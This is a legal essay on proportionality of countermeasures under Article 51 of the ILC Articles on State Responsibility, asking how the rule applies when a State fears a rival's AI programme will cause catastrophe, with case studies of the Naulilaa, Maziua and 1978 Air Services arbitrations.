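# Proportionality of countermeasures when the injury is a feared future catastrophe

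## What a countermeasure is and what Article 51 compares

A countermeasure is an act that would ordinarily break international law, but that the law excuses because the State it targets broke the law first. The international system has no police and few courts with power over unwilling States, so States have long enforced some of their rights themselves. If one State unlawfully seizes a neighbour's property, the neighbour may, within limits, stop payments it owes under a treaty until the property is returned. One of those limits, on the size of the countermeasure, is in Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility. In that 2001 text, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of 34 legal experts, set out when a State is responsible for a breach and what may follow.

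Suppose a government becomes convinced that a rival's AI programme will end in disaster, and wants to disrupt it without going to war. It might freeze the programme's funding, cut off supplies that a trade agreement guarantees, or break into the computers and sabotage the work. Under a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), States would threaten this kind of sabotage to deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Article 51 ties the amount of disruption the law allows to the "injury suffered", but in this case no injury has happened yet.

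The Articles are not a treaty. According to Tams (2002), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, the Commission formally began work in 1956 and finished in 2001, and the UN General Assembly then took note of the text and commended it to governments. Much of the text nonetheless counts as custom, the unwritten law that binds States because they follow it as law. There is good authority that Article 51 does. In a 2002 report collected in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) acknowledged that the Articles are not binding as such but held that Article 51 "sets out a recognized principle of customary international law". It added that the United States had accepted the rule.

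Some of the other conditions are less firmly established. Chatham House, the London policy institute, reports in a study of countermeasures in cyberspace that the United States called the conditions beyond necessity and proportionality "far from clear". A government that wanted fewer limits on its countermeasures would therefore have a better chance of disputing the rules on notice and negotiation than the requirement of proportionality.

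### What has to be in place before size matters

A countermeasure requires a prior internationally wrongful act (a breach, for short). Under Article 2 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a State commits a breach when conduct attributable to it violates an obligation that binds it. Tams explains that neither fault nor damage is a separate requirement unless the obligation makes it one. The State that committed the breach is called the responsible State.

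Article 42 defines the injured State, which is the State that may take countermeasures. A State qualifies if the responsible State owed it the broken obligation individually. If the obligation was owed to a group of States or to the international community as a whole, a State qualifies only if the breach specially affects it, or if the breach is of a kind that radically changes the position of all the other States with respect to their own further performance of the obligation. A mutual cap on a dangerous technology might fall into this last category, since each party keeps to it on the understanding that the others do. Article 54 leaves open what measures other States may take, and the Commission called practice on that point "embryonic".

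Because the reply would itself be a breach, it needs an excuse. Article 22 provides one, but only "if and to the extent that" the reply satisfies the rules on countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54. The words "to the extent" mean that a State whose reply is too large loses the excuse for at least the excess.

Several other responses fall outside these rules, and a worried government would do well to consider them first. Retorsion is conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation. *Countermeasures*, the Commission's commentary on this part of the Articles, gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. A State that has no treaty obligation to sell advanced chips to its rival can refuse to do so without a legal excuse and without satisfying Article 51. Necessity, under Article 25, excuses a breach that was the only way to protect an essential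 interest from a grave and imminent peril, whether or not anyone else did wrong. Self-defence, under Article 21 and the UN Charter, is a response to an armed attack and may involve force. The older word "reprisal" also covered forcible self-help, but lawyers now mostly use it for wartime measures.

If an act would be unlawful unless excused as a countermeasure, Article 49 presupposes an actual breach by the other State, and a sincere belief that one has occurred is not enough. A State that acts on its own assessment does so "at its peril", in the Commission's phrase, and if it is wrong, it is responsible for its own unlawful act. Chatham House mentions suggestions that good faith might reduce that responsibility.

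In a 2008 arbitration between the company Corn Products International and Mexico, Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure against alleged earlier breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement by the United States. *Countermeasures* reports that the tribunal treated a prior breach as "an absolute precondition". Because the United States was not a party to the case, the tribunal had no jurisdiction to decide whether it had committed a breach, and so could not uphold the defence. The case shows that the state taking a countermeasure bears the risk that nobody can establish the breach.

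Under Articles 49 and 53, a countermeasure may aim only to induce the responsible State to stop the breach and repair the damage, not to punish it, and must end once that State complies. It must also, as far as possible, let the two States resume performing their obligations afterwards. This last duty is not absolute, because some effects of even a short suspension will outlast it. Chatham House reads it as requiring a State to choose a measure with reversible effects if an effective one is available, but not necessarily the most reversible one. Freezing a laboratory's payments would satisfy this more easily than destroying the product of a year's training. The Commission warned that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

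Article 50 excludes some measures whatever their size. These are the threat or use of force and measures that affect fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or other peremptory norms (rules from which States may never depart). Article 50 also preserves diplomatic inviolability and any dispute procedure that applies between the two States. In 2007 a tribunal hearing a maritime dispute between Guyana and Suriname rejected Suriname's plea that its threat of force was a countermeasure. According to Chatham House, the exclusion also covers cyber operations that amount to force. Bombing a data centre is therefore ruled out as a countermeasure without any assessment of proportionality under Article 51, however great the feared disaster. Article 52 adds duties to demand compliance and to give notice, with an exception for urgent measures.

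### The comparison itself

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". As worded, the test first compares the countermeasure with the injury, then adjusts the result for two other factors, how grave the wrongful act was and the "rights in question".

Article 31, which deals with reparation, describes injury as including "any damage, whether material or moral" that the breach caused. Moral damage is harm with no market price. The causation requirement matters when the harm lies in the future, because a State cannot attribute to one wrongdoer the whole of a loss that several parties produced. The WTO Appellate Body drew on Article 51 for this point in 2001, in a dispute over cotton yarn from Pakistan. It held that an importing State could not attribute all of the serious damage to one exporter unless that exporter's goods alone had caused it. If five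 States were running equally dangerous AI programmes, the same reasoning would make it difficult to attribute the entire risk to one of them.

The other feature is that "suffered" and "caused" both refer to the past. The law of responsibility still takes some account of the future, because Article 36 allows compensation for lost profits, which are money that someone would have earned later, but only "insofar as" the claimant can establish them. This rule does not directly govern countermeasures, but it suggests that the objection to counting a feared loss is more that nobody can prove it than that it lies in the future.

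The word "injury" also has two meanings in the Articles. Under Article 42, a State is "injured" if the responsible State broke an obligation owed to it in one of the ways that Article specifies, even if it lost nothing. Under Article 31, injury mainly means damage. A State can therefore be an injured State with no measurable injury, for instance when a neighbour breaks a promise to admit inspectors and no harm follows. The injured State could then do almost nothing in response if Article 51 were read purely arithmetically.

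In paragraph 6 of its commentary, the Commission wrote that the assessment of proportionality must cover the "quantitative" element of the injury and also "qualitative" factors, including the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects and the seriousness of the breach. In this sense, the gravity of a breach is separate from the loss it causes. Most people would call a deliberate weapons test in defiance of a ban a graver breach than a clerical error in a shipping notice, even if the test harmed nobody and the error led to an expensive collision.

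This is the most promising part of the rule for a State that fears a catastrophe. If the rival has broken an obligation that exists to prevent mass death, the interest behind that obligation is among the most important a State can have, and the injured State can argue this before anyone has died. But the Commission did not specify, in either the Article or the commentary, whether an important interest justifies a response twice as heavy as the material loss, or a hundred times, or whether it can justify a substantial response where there is no material loss. The commentary is also slightly inconsistent. In paragraph 6 the importance of the interest is one of the factors to weigh with the quantity of injury, but in paragraph 7 "the importance of the issue of principle involved" is part of the injury. The second version is more favourable to a State that has lost little so far.

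The "rights in question" can support a countermeasure or limit it. The Commission gave the phrase a broad meaning that includes the rights of the responsible State, so a government planning to disrupt a rival's AI programme has to count the lawful research, trade and property the rival would lose. The commentary adds that the position of other States "which may be affected" may also be considered, but does not specify whether it means affected by the breach or by the countermeasure. If it means the breach, a State could point to the danger that the rival's programme poses to everyone. If it means the countermeasure, the State must consider the harm to third countries that use the same data centres or networks, which disruption might also hit. The wording allows both readings. Chatham House stresses the need for restraint, arguing that cyber operations spill over easily and so call for more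 precaution and for thinking about consequences well in advance.

There is a related limit when one breach injures many States. According to the United Nations record of a July 2000 meeting, James Crawford, the Commission's special rapporteur (the member who steers the drafting), proposed that each injured State should be able to take countermeasures proportionate to the injury it had itself suffered. On that view, a State facing a worldwide disaster would count only its own share of the loss as its injury, and would have to account for the rest through the gravity of the wrongful act or the rights in question.

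The size of a response also depends on more than quantity. An injured State may suspend an obligation unrelated to the one its opponent broke, but *Countermeasures* notes that a response in the same or a closely related field is more likely to be proportionate. Part of the reason is surely practical, since similar obligations are easier to compare. A single act, such as freezing a State's assets, may also breach several agreements, and the Commission's test is still proportionality. Committing a breach does not expose a State to every combination of countermeasures, however severe.

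### Why a measure that would work may still be too much

A countermeasure can be disproportionate even if nothing smaller would make the other State comply. In paragraph 7 of its commentary, the Commission writes that proportionality limits even measures that pass Article 49, and that it has a function "partly independent" of whether the countermeasure was necessary to secure compliance. The Commission also links proportionality to purpose, because a clearly disproportionate measure may turn out to have been punitive, and so fail under Article 49 as well.

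If a State fails to file a yearly report that a treaty requires, and only freezing its central bank's reserves would make it file, the freeze would be effective but far out of proportion to the missing report. Article 51 would forbid it, so the injured State may have to put up with the breach or find another remedy. The same holds for AI. A government may well be right that only crippling the rival's programme would stop it, but that shows only that the measure would be effective, and the government must still compare the measure with the injury.

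Not everyone has kept the two questions separate. In 2007 a tribunal hearing another complaint against the Mexican tax, by Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, found the tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued its aim by other measures that left the protection of investors intact. That judgment concerns the choice of means and requires no estimate of the injury. Several governments have also argued that purpose should help to set the limit. Their position conflicts with the Commission's text, which seems the better guide, since a limit that rose with the wrongdoer's stubbornness would do little to restrain the state taking countermeasures.

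### What changed between 1996 and 2001

The Commission's first complete draft, of 1996, required that countermeasures not be "out of proportion to the degree of gravity" of the wrongful act and its effects on the injured State. The final text states the requirement positively, saying that the response must be commensurate. It makes injury the main point of comparison, whereas the draft had put gravity first, alongside effects. It also adds the rights in question, which include those of the responsible State, while the draft had mentioned only effects on the injured State. The word "commensurate" came from the International Court of Justice, which used it in 1997 in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case between Hungary and Slovakia.

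Tams thought the result "only marginally different" from the draft, but the Commission's explanation suggests that it considered the change more significant. It wrote in paragraph 5 that a negative formulation "might allow too much latitude" at a time of concern about abuse. The concern was partly about unequal power. The United Nations record shows that in July 2000 one member, Kateka, warned that strong States might use countermeasures against weak ones, whose own replies might not go beyond notes of protest. The looser approach also had respectable support. An earlier United Nations text, in French, traced it to the 1978 Air Services arbitration between the United States and France and to the American *Restatement of the Law Third*, an influential summary of the law, in which countermeasures need only be "not out of proportion to the violation and the injury suffered".

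Tams is probably right for most disputes. When both sides can see roughly how much harm the breach caused, a response that is not out of proportion will usually also be commensurate. The wording matters more when the injury is uncertain. Under the negative form, a State whose injury nobody can measure has a decent argument that nobody can show its response to be excessive, whereas the positive form requires it to show that its response matches the injury. Chatham House also reads Article 51 as requiring greater equivalence and leaving injured States less latitude, although it accepts that the assessment is approximate under either wording.

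Article 51 became more important when the Commission deleted another article's ban, included in the 1996 draft, on countermeasures that consisted of "extreme economic or political coercion". It did so during its second reading, partly because State practice did not support the ban and partly, Tams reports, because it considered that proportionality protected the responsible State well enough. Using economic measures to cripple a rival's computing industry is therefore not automatically unlawful. Its lawfulness depends on the size of the injury, which nobody knows when the catastrophe has not happened.

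The test is hard to apply to a feared catastrophe for two reasons. The first is that there may be no breach. Building a dangerous AI system violates international law only if some obligation forbids building it, or forbids building it carelessly. Chatham House states the orthodox view that a State may not take countermeasures in anticipation of a wrongful act. Without a breach, the question of proportionality does not arise, and even a mild response is unlawful if it breaks an obligation and has no other legal excuse.

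The second strain appears when there is a breach but the loss is unknown. A rival might exceed an agreed limit on training without having hurt anyone yet. An economist would use expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 1% chance of 100 million deaths is an expected loss of one million deaths. If one government puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 10%, their figures differ by a factor of a hundred, and Article 51 contains no method for choosing between them. Chatham House thinks a later judge of proportionality should consider the injured State's circumstances at the time it acted, so the law might make some allowance for an honest overestimate of the injury, though not for a mistaken belief in a breach. But that helps only if exposure to a risk counts as an "injury suffered", and neither the Article nor its commentary settles whether it does.

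## Naulilaa: German reprisals in Angola, 1914

In 1928 three Swiss arbitrators held that a German colonial government could not lawfully answer the deaths of three of its men with six armed attacks on Portuguese posts. *Naulila 1914. World War I in Angola and International Law* (Zollmann 2016) describes their award as a landmark that is still relevant to modern law. The German losses were known, so the injury and the response were unusually easy to compare. The arbitrators also dealt with an attack that a German officer launched because he feared being attacked, a plot that came to nothing, and an uprising after a Portuguese retreat. These less familiar parts of the case are closer to the problem of a feared catastrophe.

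The Treaty of Versailles allowed Allied countries to claim compensation for acts German authorities committed against them after 31 July 1914, while they were still neutral. Portugal, which was neutral until Germany declared war on it in March 1916, claimed for losses in its African colonies, in Belgium and at sea. In *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne*, De Meuron, Guex and Fazy (1929) decided what Germany was liable for in the colonies and left the amounts for a second award.

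### The shooting at the fort

In October 1914 German South West Africa, now Namibia, was short of food. Its governor, Seitz, heard that a food convoy was on its way through Portuguese Angola, and sent a district governor, Schultze-Jena, with about twenty men to ask for permission to import it. They camped on Portuguese soil, about 12 km from the fort of Naulilaa. A Portuguese lieutenant, Sereno, found them and at first told them to leave. The two men then talked through a German interpreter who barely knew Portuguese. Sereno wanted Schultze-Jena to see his captain at Cuamato, some 50 km from the fort, but the interpreter thought the captain was at Naulilaa.

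The next morning, 19 October, they rode to the fort together, but Schultze-Jena found no captain there. When he refused to go on to Cuamato and mounted his horse to leave, Sereno took hold of the bridle. According to every eyewitness except the interpreter, Schultze-Jena levelled his carbine and one of his officers drew a pistol. Sereno, who was unarmed, ordered his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and two German officers died, and the Portuguese interned the interpreter and a soldier.

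Seitz responded with force. On 31 October German troops destroyed the fort of Cuangar, on the lower Cubango river, and by 15 November they had destroyed four more posts in the region. A larger expedition under Major Franck reached Naulilaa on 18 December and defeated the Portuguese troops there in a violent battle. It took the fort and began its return the following day.

### Three reasons for rejecting the German defence

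Germany argued that the attacks were lawful reprisals. The arbitrators took their definition of a reprisal from recent German writing: an act of self-help by which an injured State, after an unsuccessful demand, responds to a breach by temporarily setting aside some rule of international law. They found that Portugal had committed no breach. A neutral State may disarm and intern soldiers of a country at war who enter its territory armed, so the captain's order to do so was lawful. The deaths were an accident, caused by the interpreter's mistakes, some imprudence on Schultze-Jena's part, and a gesture that Sereno could reasonably take for a threat to his life. Since any reprisal requires a prior breach, the absence of one would have been enough to defeat the German argument.

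Even if Portugal had committed a breach, the arbitrators wrote, Germany had not first demanded satisfaction. For several nights Seitz had broadcast news of the "assassination", uncoded, to the German wireless posts, and Germany claimed that the broadcasts also served as a demand on the Portuguese. The arbitrators replied that German officials had merely told one another about the supposed offence. The messages had apparently never reached the Portuguese authorities, and the Germans could easily have delivered a letter to one of the border posts. Only necessity justifies force, so a State must first try to obtain satisfaction by lawful means.

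Their last reason was proportion. They found an "evident disproportion" between the incident at Naulilaa and the six acts of reprisal that followed it.

The authority of this last finding is debatable. Viktor Bruns, a German jurist whose critical note appeared together with the award, complained that the arbitrators had no need to discuss the demand or proportion once they had found no breach. He was logically right, but the arbitrators called each of these two reasons decisive and repeated them in their conclusion, so the reasons are better described as alternative grounds than as passing remarks. The more serious weakness is that the arbitrators compared the attacks with an offence that, on their own findings, never took place, and did not say how grave an offence they had in mind.

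Bruns thought the killing of the mission's leader was an especially serious breach because, in his view, Sereno had agreed to talks and so the official mission had a right to safe conduct. He recalled that Germany's arrest of a mere border official from France had nearly led to war in 1887. The number of dead is the same on either account, but the gravity of the act differs, and with it the size of the response that a State might claim to be entitled to.

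### How much room "out of all proportion" leaves

Naulilaa is known for the rule that a reprisal is unlawful if it is out of all proportion (*hors de toute proportion*) to the act that provoked it. The arbitrators, De Meuron, Guex and Fazy, treated this rule as a minimum and left open whether the law demanded more. They observed that writers had until recently been unanimous in requiring some proportion, that most still required it, and that a few of the most modern did not. They thought the law itself had been moving since the war towards a ban on excess. They concluded that even if the law did not require a reprisal to match the offence approximately, it certainly prohibited one that was out of all proportion to it. Germany had gone further in its own pleadings, accepting that the harm done by the second act must be proportionate to the harm done by the first.

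Bruns took the same passage as an admission that the law before the war did not require proportionality, and objected that a newer rule could not govern events in 1914. He seems to have misread it. The requirement was the older view, and the arbitrators cited sources for it going back to a draft code of 1874.

A minimum of this kind leaves a State a good deal of freedom. Germany argued that the three deaths justified the attack on Cuangar, and that Portugal's later detention of the two prisoners and expulsion of a German vice-consul justified the other attacks. The arbitrators answered that the internment was lawful and that the vice-consul was still in place on 28 November. By then the first five posts had fallen, and a month had passed since the Germans decided on the Franck expedition. A State cannot justify its response by a grievance that arose afterwards. The arbitrators found six attacks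 excessive, but they never said whether the destruction of Cuangar alone would have been acceptable, and perhaps it would have been.

The arbitrators also reached their conclusion without valuing the damage on either side, since they had postponed all questions of amount. They could do so because the shooting and the attacks had both happened and the gap between them was obvious. Such a gap is much harder to find when the injury is a forecast. Suppose that a breach creates a danger which some experts value at 1 billion dollars and others at 100 billion, and that the injured State's response costs the wrongdoer 20 billion. The response is twenty times the lower figure and a fifth of the higher one. A judge would have to decide which experts to believe before calling it out of all proportion, and the later word "commensurate" leaves the same difficulty.

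The award contains a hint about whether future harm counts at all. The definition the arbitrators started from mentions avoiding new offences as a purpose of reprisals. When they assessed the proportionality of the attacks, however, they compared them only with the incident at Naulilaa, not with any further shootings the attacks might have prevented. This is weak evidence, because Germany did not raise the point, according to the arbitrators' summary of its argument.

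Bruns would have measured the reprisals by their purpose, which he argued was to force the wrongdoer to make amends. In his view, nobody can call a reprisal unlawful until it has succeeded. A State that feared a catastrophe could then keep increasing the pressure until its rival gave up the programme. The Commission's commentary rejects this approach.

The German reprisals were armed attacks, which Article 50 now excludes whatever their size, so the award does not show how much force a State may use. It remains useful for the order in which it takes the questions, and for the idea that even a genuine injury does not justify an unlimited response. But disproportion is probably easier to recognise in lives and burnt forts than between, say, a frozen bank account and a broken promise to admit inspectors.

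### Maziua: striking first out of fear

Two months before the shooting, an incident closer to a preventive strike took place on the other side of the continent. The German post of Sasabara and the Portuguese post of Maziua faced each other across the river between German East Africa and Mozambique. In August 1914 a rumour spread in the German colony that Portugal had declared war. The colony's governor, Schnee, asked the Portuguese authorities for clarification and meanwhile ordered his border posts to commit no hostile act. He sent the order by wireless, but Sasabara had no receiver, and an ordinary telegram to its commander, Dr Weck, arrived too late.

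Weck believed the Portuguese were about to attack him and decided to strike first. At five in the morning on 24 August, his men surprised the post at Maziua. They killed the Portuguese commander when he came out of his room holding a revolver. Their bullets also hit two local women, one of whom died. The men took the arms, ammunition and money, set fire to the post and withdrew. Germany and Portugal were not at war. When Schnee learned this, he sent his regrets, ordered the return of the weapons and opened an investigation of Weck, which ended without charges.

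The arbitrators record that Germany accepted responsibility for the attack in principle and disputed only how much it owed. It did not plead that Weck's fear excused him. That is consistent with the modern rule that a State which acts on a mistaken belief in a breach does so at its own risk. But this was a concession by Germany, not a ruling, and the facts favoured Portugal because Weck was wrong about the war and acted against his governor's policy. A government worried about a rival's AI programme would want to argue that its fear was well founded, and the arbitrators never had to consider such a case.

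The arbitrators gave fear some weight in judging the Portuguese. They thought the captain's order to disarm Schultze-Jena's party was less open to the charge of excess because, after the attack on Maziua, he had some reason to be afraid. But the captain was using a power that a neutral State already had, and his fear only helped to show that he had used it reasonably. By the same reasoning, a government's fear of a rival would not by itself excuse a breach of a trade agreement. The arbitrators added that the attack on Maziua called for some moderation in Germany's later reprisals, although they said they did not need this argument.

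The arbitrators made Germany pay for the deaths, the wounded woman and the damaged property at Maziua, but refused to add the cost of Portuguese military expeditions. The Portuguese government had decided on 18 August, six days before the attack, to send the first expedition. It sent the second, in September 1915, mainly as routine relief for the first and to protect Portugal's neutrality in case German troops retreated across the border. So Portugal could not recover what it had spent to guard against a general danger. A State that spent heavily on protecting itself from a rival's AI programme might well meet the same objection, since it would have to show that it spent the money because of the breach rather than the general danger.

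The arbitrators also considered a danger that never materialised. In July 1915 the Portuguese arrested a man coming from German East Africa. He was carrying a call to holy war from the Ottoman sultan, letters urging Muslims in the Portuguese colony to revolt, and 120 dynamite bombs. Portugal alleged that Schnee had countersigned the sultan's proclamation. The arbitrators thought there was serious evidence of German involvement, but nobody had produced the original documents. They decided it was pointless to investigate further because the attempt had failed and no disturbance had followed. They wrote that proof of an active German role might have justified a diplomatic protest, but could not support a claim under this provision of the Versailles treaty, which required damage.

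The decision counts against treating the harm a plot might have caused as actual damage. But the arbitrators did not say that the incitement was lawful, or that an unsuccessful plot can never justify a countermeasure. They were applying a claims treaty, and a claims tribunal has nothing to compensate when no damage has occurred. Article 51 also takes account of the gravity of the wrongful act, and smuggling 120 bombs to start a revolt is surely grave whether or not it works.

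### The uprising after the Portuguese retreat

Portugal's largest claim sought compensation from Germany for what happened after the battle of Naulilaa. The Portuguese army retreated, and local peoples rose against colonial rule across a large and fertile region. Fighting among these peoples, looting and a severe drought made the disaster worse, and in 1915 Portugal sent a costly expedition to retake the territory.

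Portugal first alleged that German agents had prepared the revolt. The arbitrators found no adequate proof of this, and noted that after the battle the German commander had tried to contact the Portuguese to prevent or contain the revolt. They then asked whether Germany was liable simply because the revolt would not have occurred without the German attack.

The arbitrators refused to charge Germany with the cost of subduing the Kwanyama, a people on the border who had been resisting Portuguese rule before the war. In his history, Zollmann describes how Mandume, the Kwanyama king, took advantage of the Portuguese defeat and how his forces drove the colonial troops out of southern Angola. If so, the defeat at Naulilaa also helped the Kwanyama, and it may be too simple to treat their resistance as a wholly separate cause.

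The arbitrators thought the other peoples' revolt was very probably connected with the battle. Earlier tribunals had disagreed about such indirect damage. The *Alabama* arbitrators had excluded it, while several later tribunals had awarded compensation. De Meuron, Guex and Fazy took a middle course. They reasoned that it would be unfair to make the victim bear losses which the wrongdoer had foreseen, and perhaps even wanted, merely because there were intermediate steps between his act and the loss. But he is not liable for losses connected with his act only by an unforeseen series of exceptional circumstances, which depended on causes he could neither control nor foresee.

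Germany did not have to pay for most of the damage in Angola, because that damage resulted from decisions Portugal had made freely. The Germans had come to destroy one fort and did not pursue the defeated army, but the Portuguese command overestimated them and retreated much further than it had first planned. It prolonged the retreat mainly because it heard an explosion and thought the Germans were threatening its communications, when in fact a Portuguese garrison had blown up its own fort under orders. The command also declined the German offer to talk about preventing a revolt. The arbitrators did not criticise these decisions as military judgments.

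The arbitrators still promised Portugal an additional sum for the revolt, based on fairness and kept within narrow limits because most of the causes had nothing to do with Germany. The Germans could not foresee how far the revolt would spread, but they should have expected serious consequences for Portuguese authority. Portugal had conquered the region only a few years before, and the inhabitants would naturally take advantage of a Portuguese defeat. Bruns objected that the two governments had never authorized the arbitrators to decide by fairness.

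Under this approach, the wrongdoer has to foresee only the kind of harm, not its full extent, but his share of responsibility is small if the extent depends largely on other people's choices. If a State unlawfully released a dangerous AI system, a rival could argue that the releasing State should have expected others to misuse it, even if nobody could have predicted how. The releasing State could reply that its share was small, particularly if a government had ignored warnings or a criminal group had made the decisive choice.

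The arbitrators' use of foreseeability is only a limited guide to feared future injuries, because they applied it to losses that had already occurred. They used it to decide which of those losses Germany had to pay for, not to treat a possible loss as an actual one. They were also setting compensation, and a tribunal that sets compensation too low leaves the victim with part of the loss. If a State overestimates a feared injury when it chooses a countermeasure, the target suffers real damage because of something that may never happen. That risk seems to merit more caution about uncertain harm.

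### What the 1930 award paid for

The final award of 30 June 1930, also published as *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1933), valued the claims concerning Africa, Belgium and losses at sea. The total was 48,226,468.30 gold marks, according to the United Nations' *Execution of German-Portuguese Arbitral Award of June 30th, 1930* (1933). Portugal could not collect this as a separate debt because another tribunal held in 1933 that the Young Plan, the general settlement of Germany's war debts, already covered it.

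In the 1930 award, the arbitrators required strict proof that a German authority had committed an unlawful act, and when, because their jurisdiction depended on it. They were less strict about the amount of the loss. A Portuguese company claimed about 1.3 million gold marks for a car factory near Liège that German authorities had seized. Nobody had valued the damage at the time and it could no longer be done, so the arbitrators estimated it at 200,000 marks before interest. They awarded nothing to a man whose 17 trunks had disappeared after he gave them to the Belgian railways, because he could not show that German authorities or troops had taken them before March 1916. Portugal argued that the unlawful invasion of Belgium had caused such losses, but the arbitrators replied that the invasion had provided the occasion for them, and that only concrete acts of seizure or destruction could be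 the cause.

The award therefore gives a State facing a possible AI disaster some support for arguing that a loss is not zero just because it is difficult to calculate. But the arbitrators made their generous estimates only after they had established that an unlawful act had caused someone a loss. They also refused Portugal's request for a further payment as punishment, holding that the treaty did not allow it and that they had no jurisdiction to order it.

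One of the claims at sea concerned the *Cysne*, a Portuguese steamer that a German submarine sank in May 1915 while it was carrying pit props to Wales. Germany had broken the accepted rules of naval war by adding pit props to its list of forbidden war cargo, in reprisal for similar British additions. The arbitrators agreed that Germany could answer Britain's unlawful additions with one of its own, but held that it could not enforce this against Portugal, which had done nothing to provoke it. They distinguished the sinking from a lawful reprisal against one State that happens to hurt citizens of another, which the State taking the reprisal would normally try to avoid or limit. The German measure had struck neutral ships directly and on purpose. On the same reasoning, if a government sabotaged a rival's AI programme by deliberately disabling a chip supplier in a third country, its quarrel with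 the rival would not excuse the harm to that country, however small that harm was compared with the catastrophe the government feared.

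## Air Services: halted flights between France and the United States, 1978

Fifty years after the Naulilaa award, another panel of three arbitrators upheld a much milder reprisal. France had stopped the American airline Pan Am from flying to Paris with a change of aircraft in London, and the United States had responded by ordering Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles. According to the United Nations commentary on the Articles, lawyers have preferred "countermeasures" to "reprisals" at least since this case. The arbitrators compared losses that nobody had measured and let a question of principle add to the injury, and a State that fears a catastrophe would like to do the same when judging whether its countermeasures are proportionate.

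Damrosch (2019), in *The Legitimacy of Economic Sanctions as Countermeasures for Wrongful Acts*, recalls that there were few if any precedents when she researched the question as a new lawyer at the US State Department. She helped to present the American case, so she writes about it as a participant.

### A smaller aircraft in London

In a treaty of 27 March 1946, France and the United States agreed to let each other's airlines fly certain routes. In April 1960 they added two routes, one for American airlines from the West Coast to Paris through London and one for French airlines to Los Angeles through Montreal. Neither country's airlines could carry local passengers between London and Paris or between Montreal and Los Angeles. The full award is in the United Nations' *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978).

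Pan Am had last flown its route in March 1975. On 20 February 1978 it told the French aviation authority that it would resume service on 1 May, with six flights a week in each direction. Passengers would cross the Atlantic in a Boeing 747 and change in London to a smaller Boeing 727. Airlines call this a "change of gauge". Damrosch's earlier article, *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* (1980), explains that it would have let Pan Am use its fleet most economically.

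The French authority refused on 14 March. The 1946 treaty allowed changes of gauge in France and in the United States, within limits, but did not mention changes in a third country. France interpreted this omission as prohibiting them, while the United States thought it left them permitted.

Pan Am flew anyway, and on 1 and 2 May the French police only wrote reports. On 3 May they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport and told its captain to return to London with the passengers and freight still on board. Pan Am then suspended the service.

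The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration, on the understanding that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. It also began to apply pressure. On 9 May the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated air transport, ordered Air France and a second French airline to file their schedules. On 31 May it ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July, for as long as France barred Pan Am's service. The President had ten days to block the order but did not do so.

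On 11 July, the day before the order was due to take effect, the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate, under which the Board withdrew its orders, so Air France never had to cancel a flight. France later complained that the pressure had forced it into concessions, including a fast timetable and a binding decision on Pan Am's rights. The United States replied that these concessions were illusory.

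While the case was pending, Pan Am could make 95 flights in each direction between London and Paris. *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* describes this as service on exactly half the days between the start of the dispute and the deadline for the decision. Splitting the days equally gave the same weight to each side's view of the law. This was the closest anyone in the case came to discounting a claim for its uncertainty, although neither government presented the equal split as an estimate of its chances of winning.

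Willem Riphagen, a Dutch lawyer who later became the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on State responsibility, presided over the tribunal. The United States chose Thomas Ehrlich and France chose Paul Reuter. In a binding decision on 9 December 1978, the tribunal held by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London as long as the journey remained one continuous service. It also held unanimously that the United States had the right to act against Air France, but this part of the award was an advisory opinion, which the two governments had promised to use their "best efforts" to carry out.

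The leading passage on proportionality therefore comes from a non-binding opinion about an order that nobody carried out, but the passage has still been influential. In 1979 the US Congress wrote a similar power of retaliation into its aviation law, and a Senate committee cited the award in support of the right to take proportional countermeasures. The Commission later quoted the passage at length in its commentary on Article 51.

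### The comparison in paragraph 83

France argued that the American response was too large because it targeted an undisputed right, Air France's right to fly to Los Angeles, over a disputed one. It also argued that the order would have cost Air France far more than the French refusal cost Pan Am. The United States answered that the two services were roughly equivalent, that suspending an undisputed service could be a proportionate response to the refusal of a disputed one, and that the French airlines had not used an opportunity to complain to the Board about the scope of the measures.

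The arbitrators dealt with proportionality in a single paragraph, number 83. They began with a rule that both governments had invoked, that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach". This wording allows the countermeasure and the breach to differ in amount. They added that judging proportionality is not easy and can at best be done approximately.

The arbitrators treated Pan Am's losses and those Air France would have suffered as relevant, but in a dispute between States they thought it essential to consider also "the importance of the questions of principle arising from the alleged breach". By turning Pan Am away, France had taken the position that airlines could not change gauge in third countries without its approval. The United States had built its air transport policy on a large number of agreements with other countries, so it had more at stake than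 one route to Paris. In light of that policy, the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate" to the French ones.

The arbitrators said that neither side had given them enough evidence to confirm or rule out proportionality in these terms, so they had to rely on what they called "a very approximative appreciation".

The lack of evidence therefore favoured the United States. The arbitrators upheld its order because nobody had shown that it was clearly disproportionate, even though nobody had shown that it was proportionate either. This approach did little harm in a dispute over a few flights a week, but it could do much more if the injury were a feared catastrophe.

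Perhaps one should not make too much of the Commission's later choice of the word "commensurate", though it suggests a stricter approach. Like David Caron, another American lawyer, Damrosch warns against parsing the Articles as if they were a treaty. She thinks the rules on countermeasures are a series of uneasy compromises, and that some go further than States do in practice. She accepts proportionality itself, which she considers consistent with many other areas of law. But if she is right about the text, the change of wording does not settle what a tribunal should do today when the evidence is missing.

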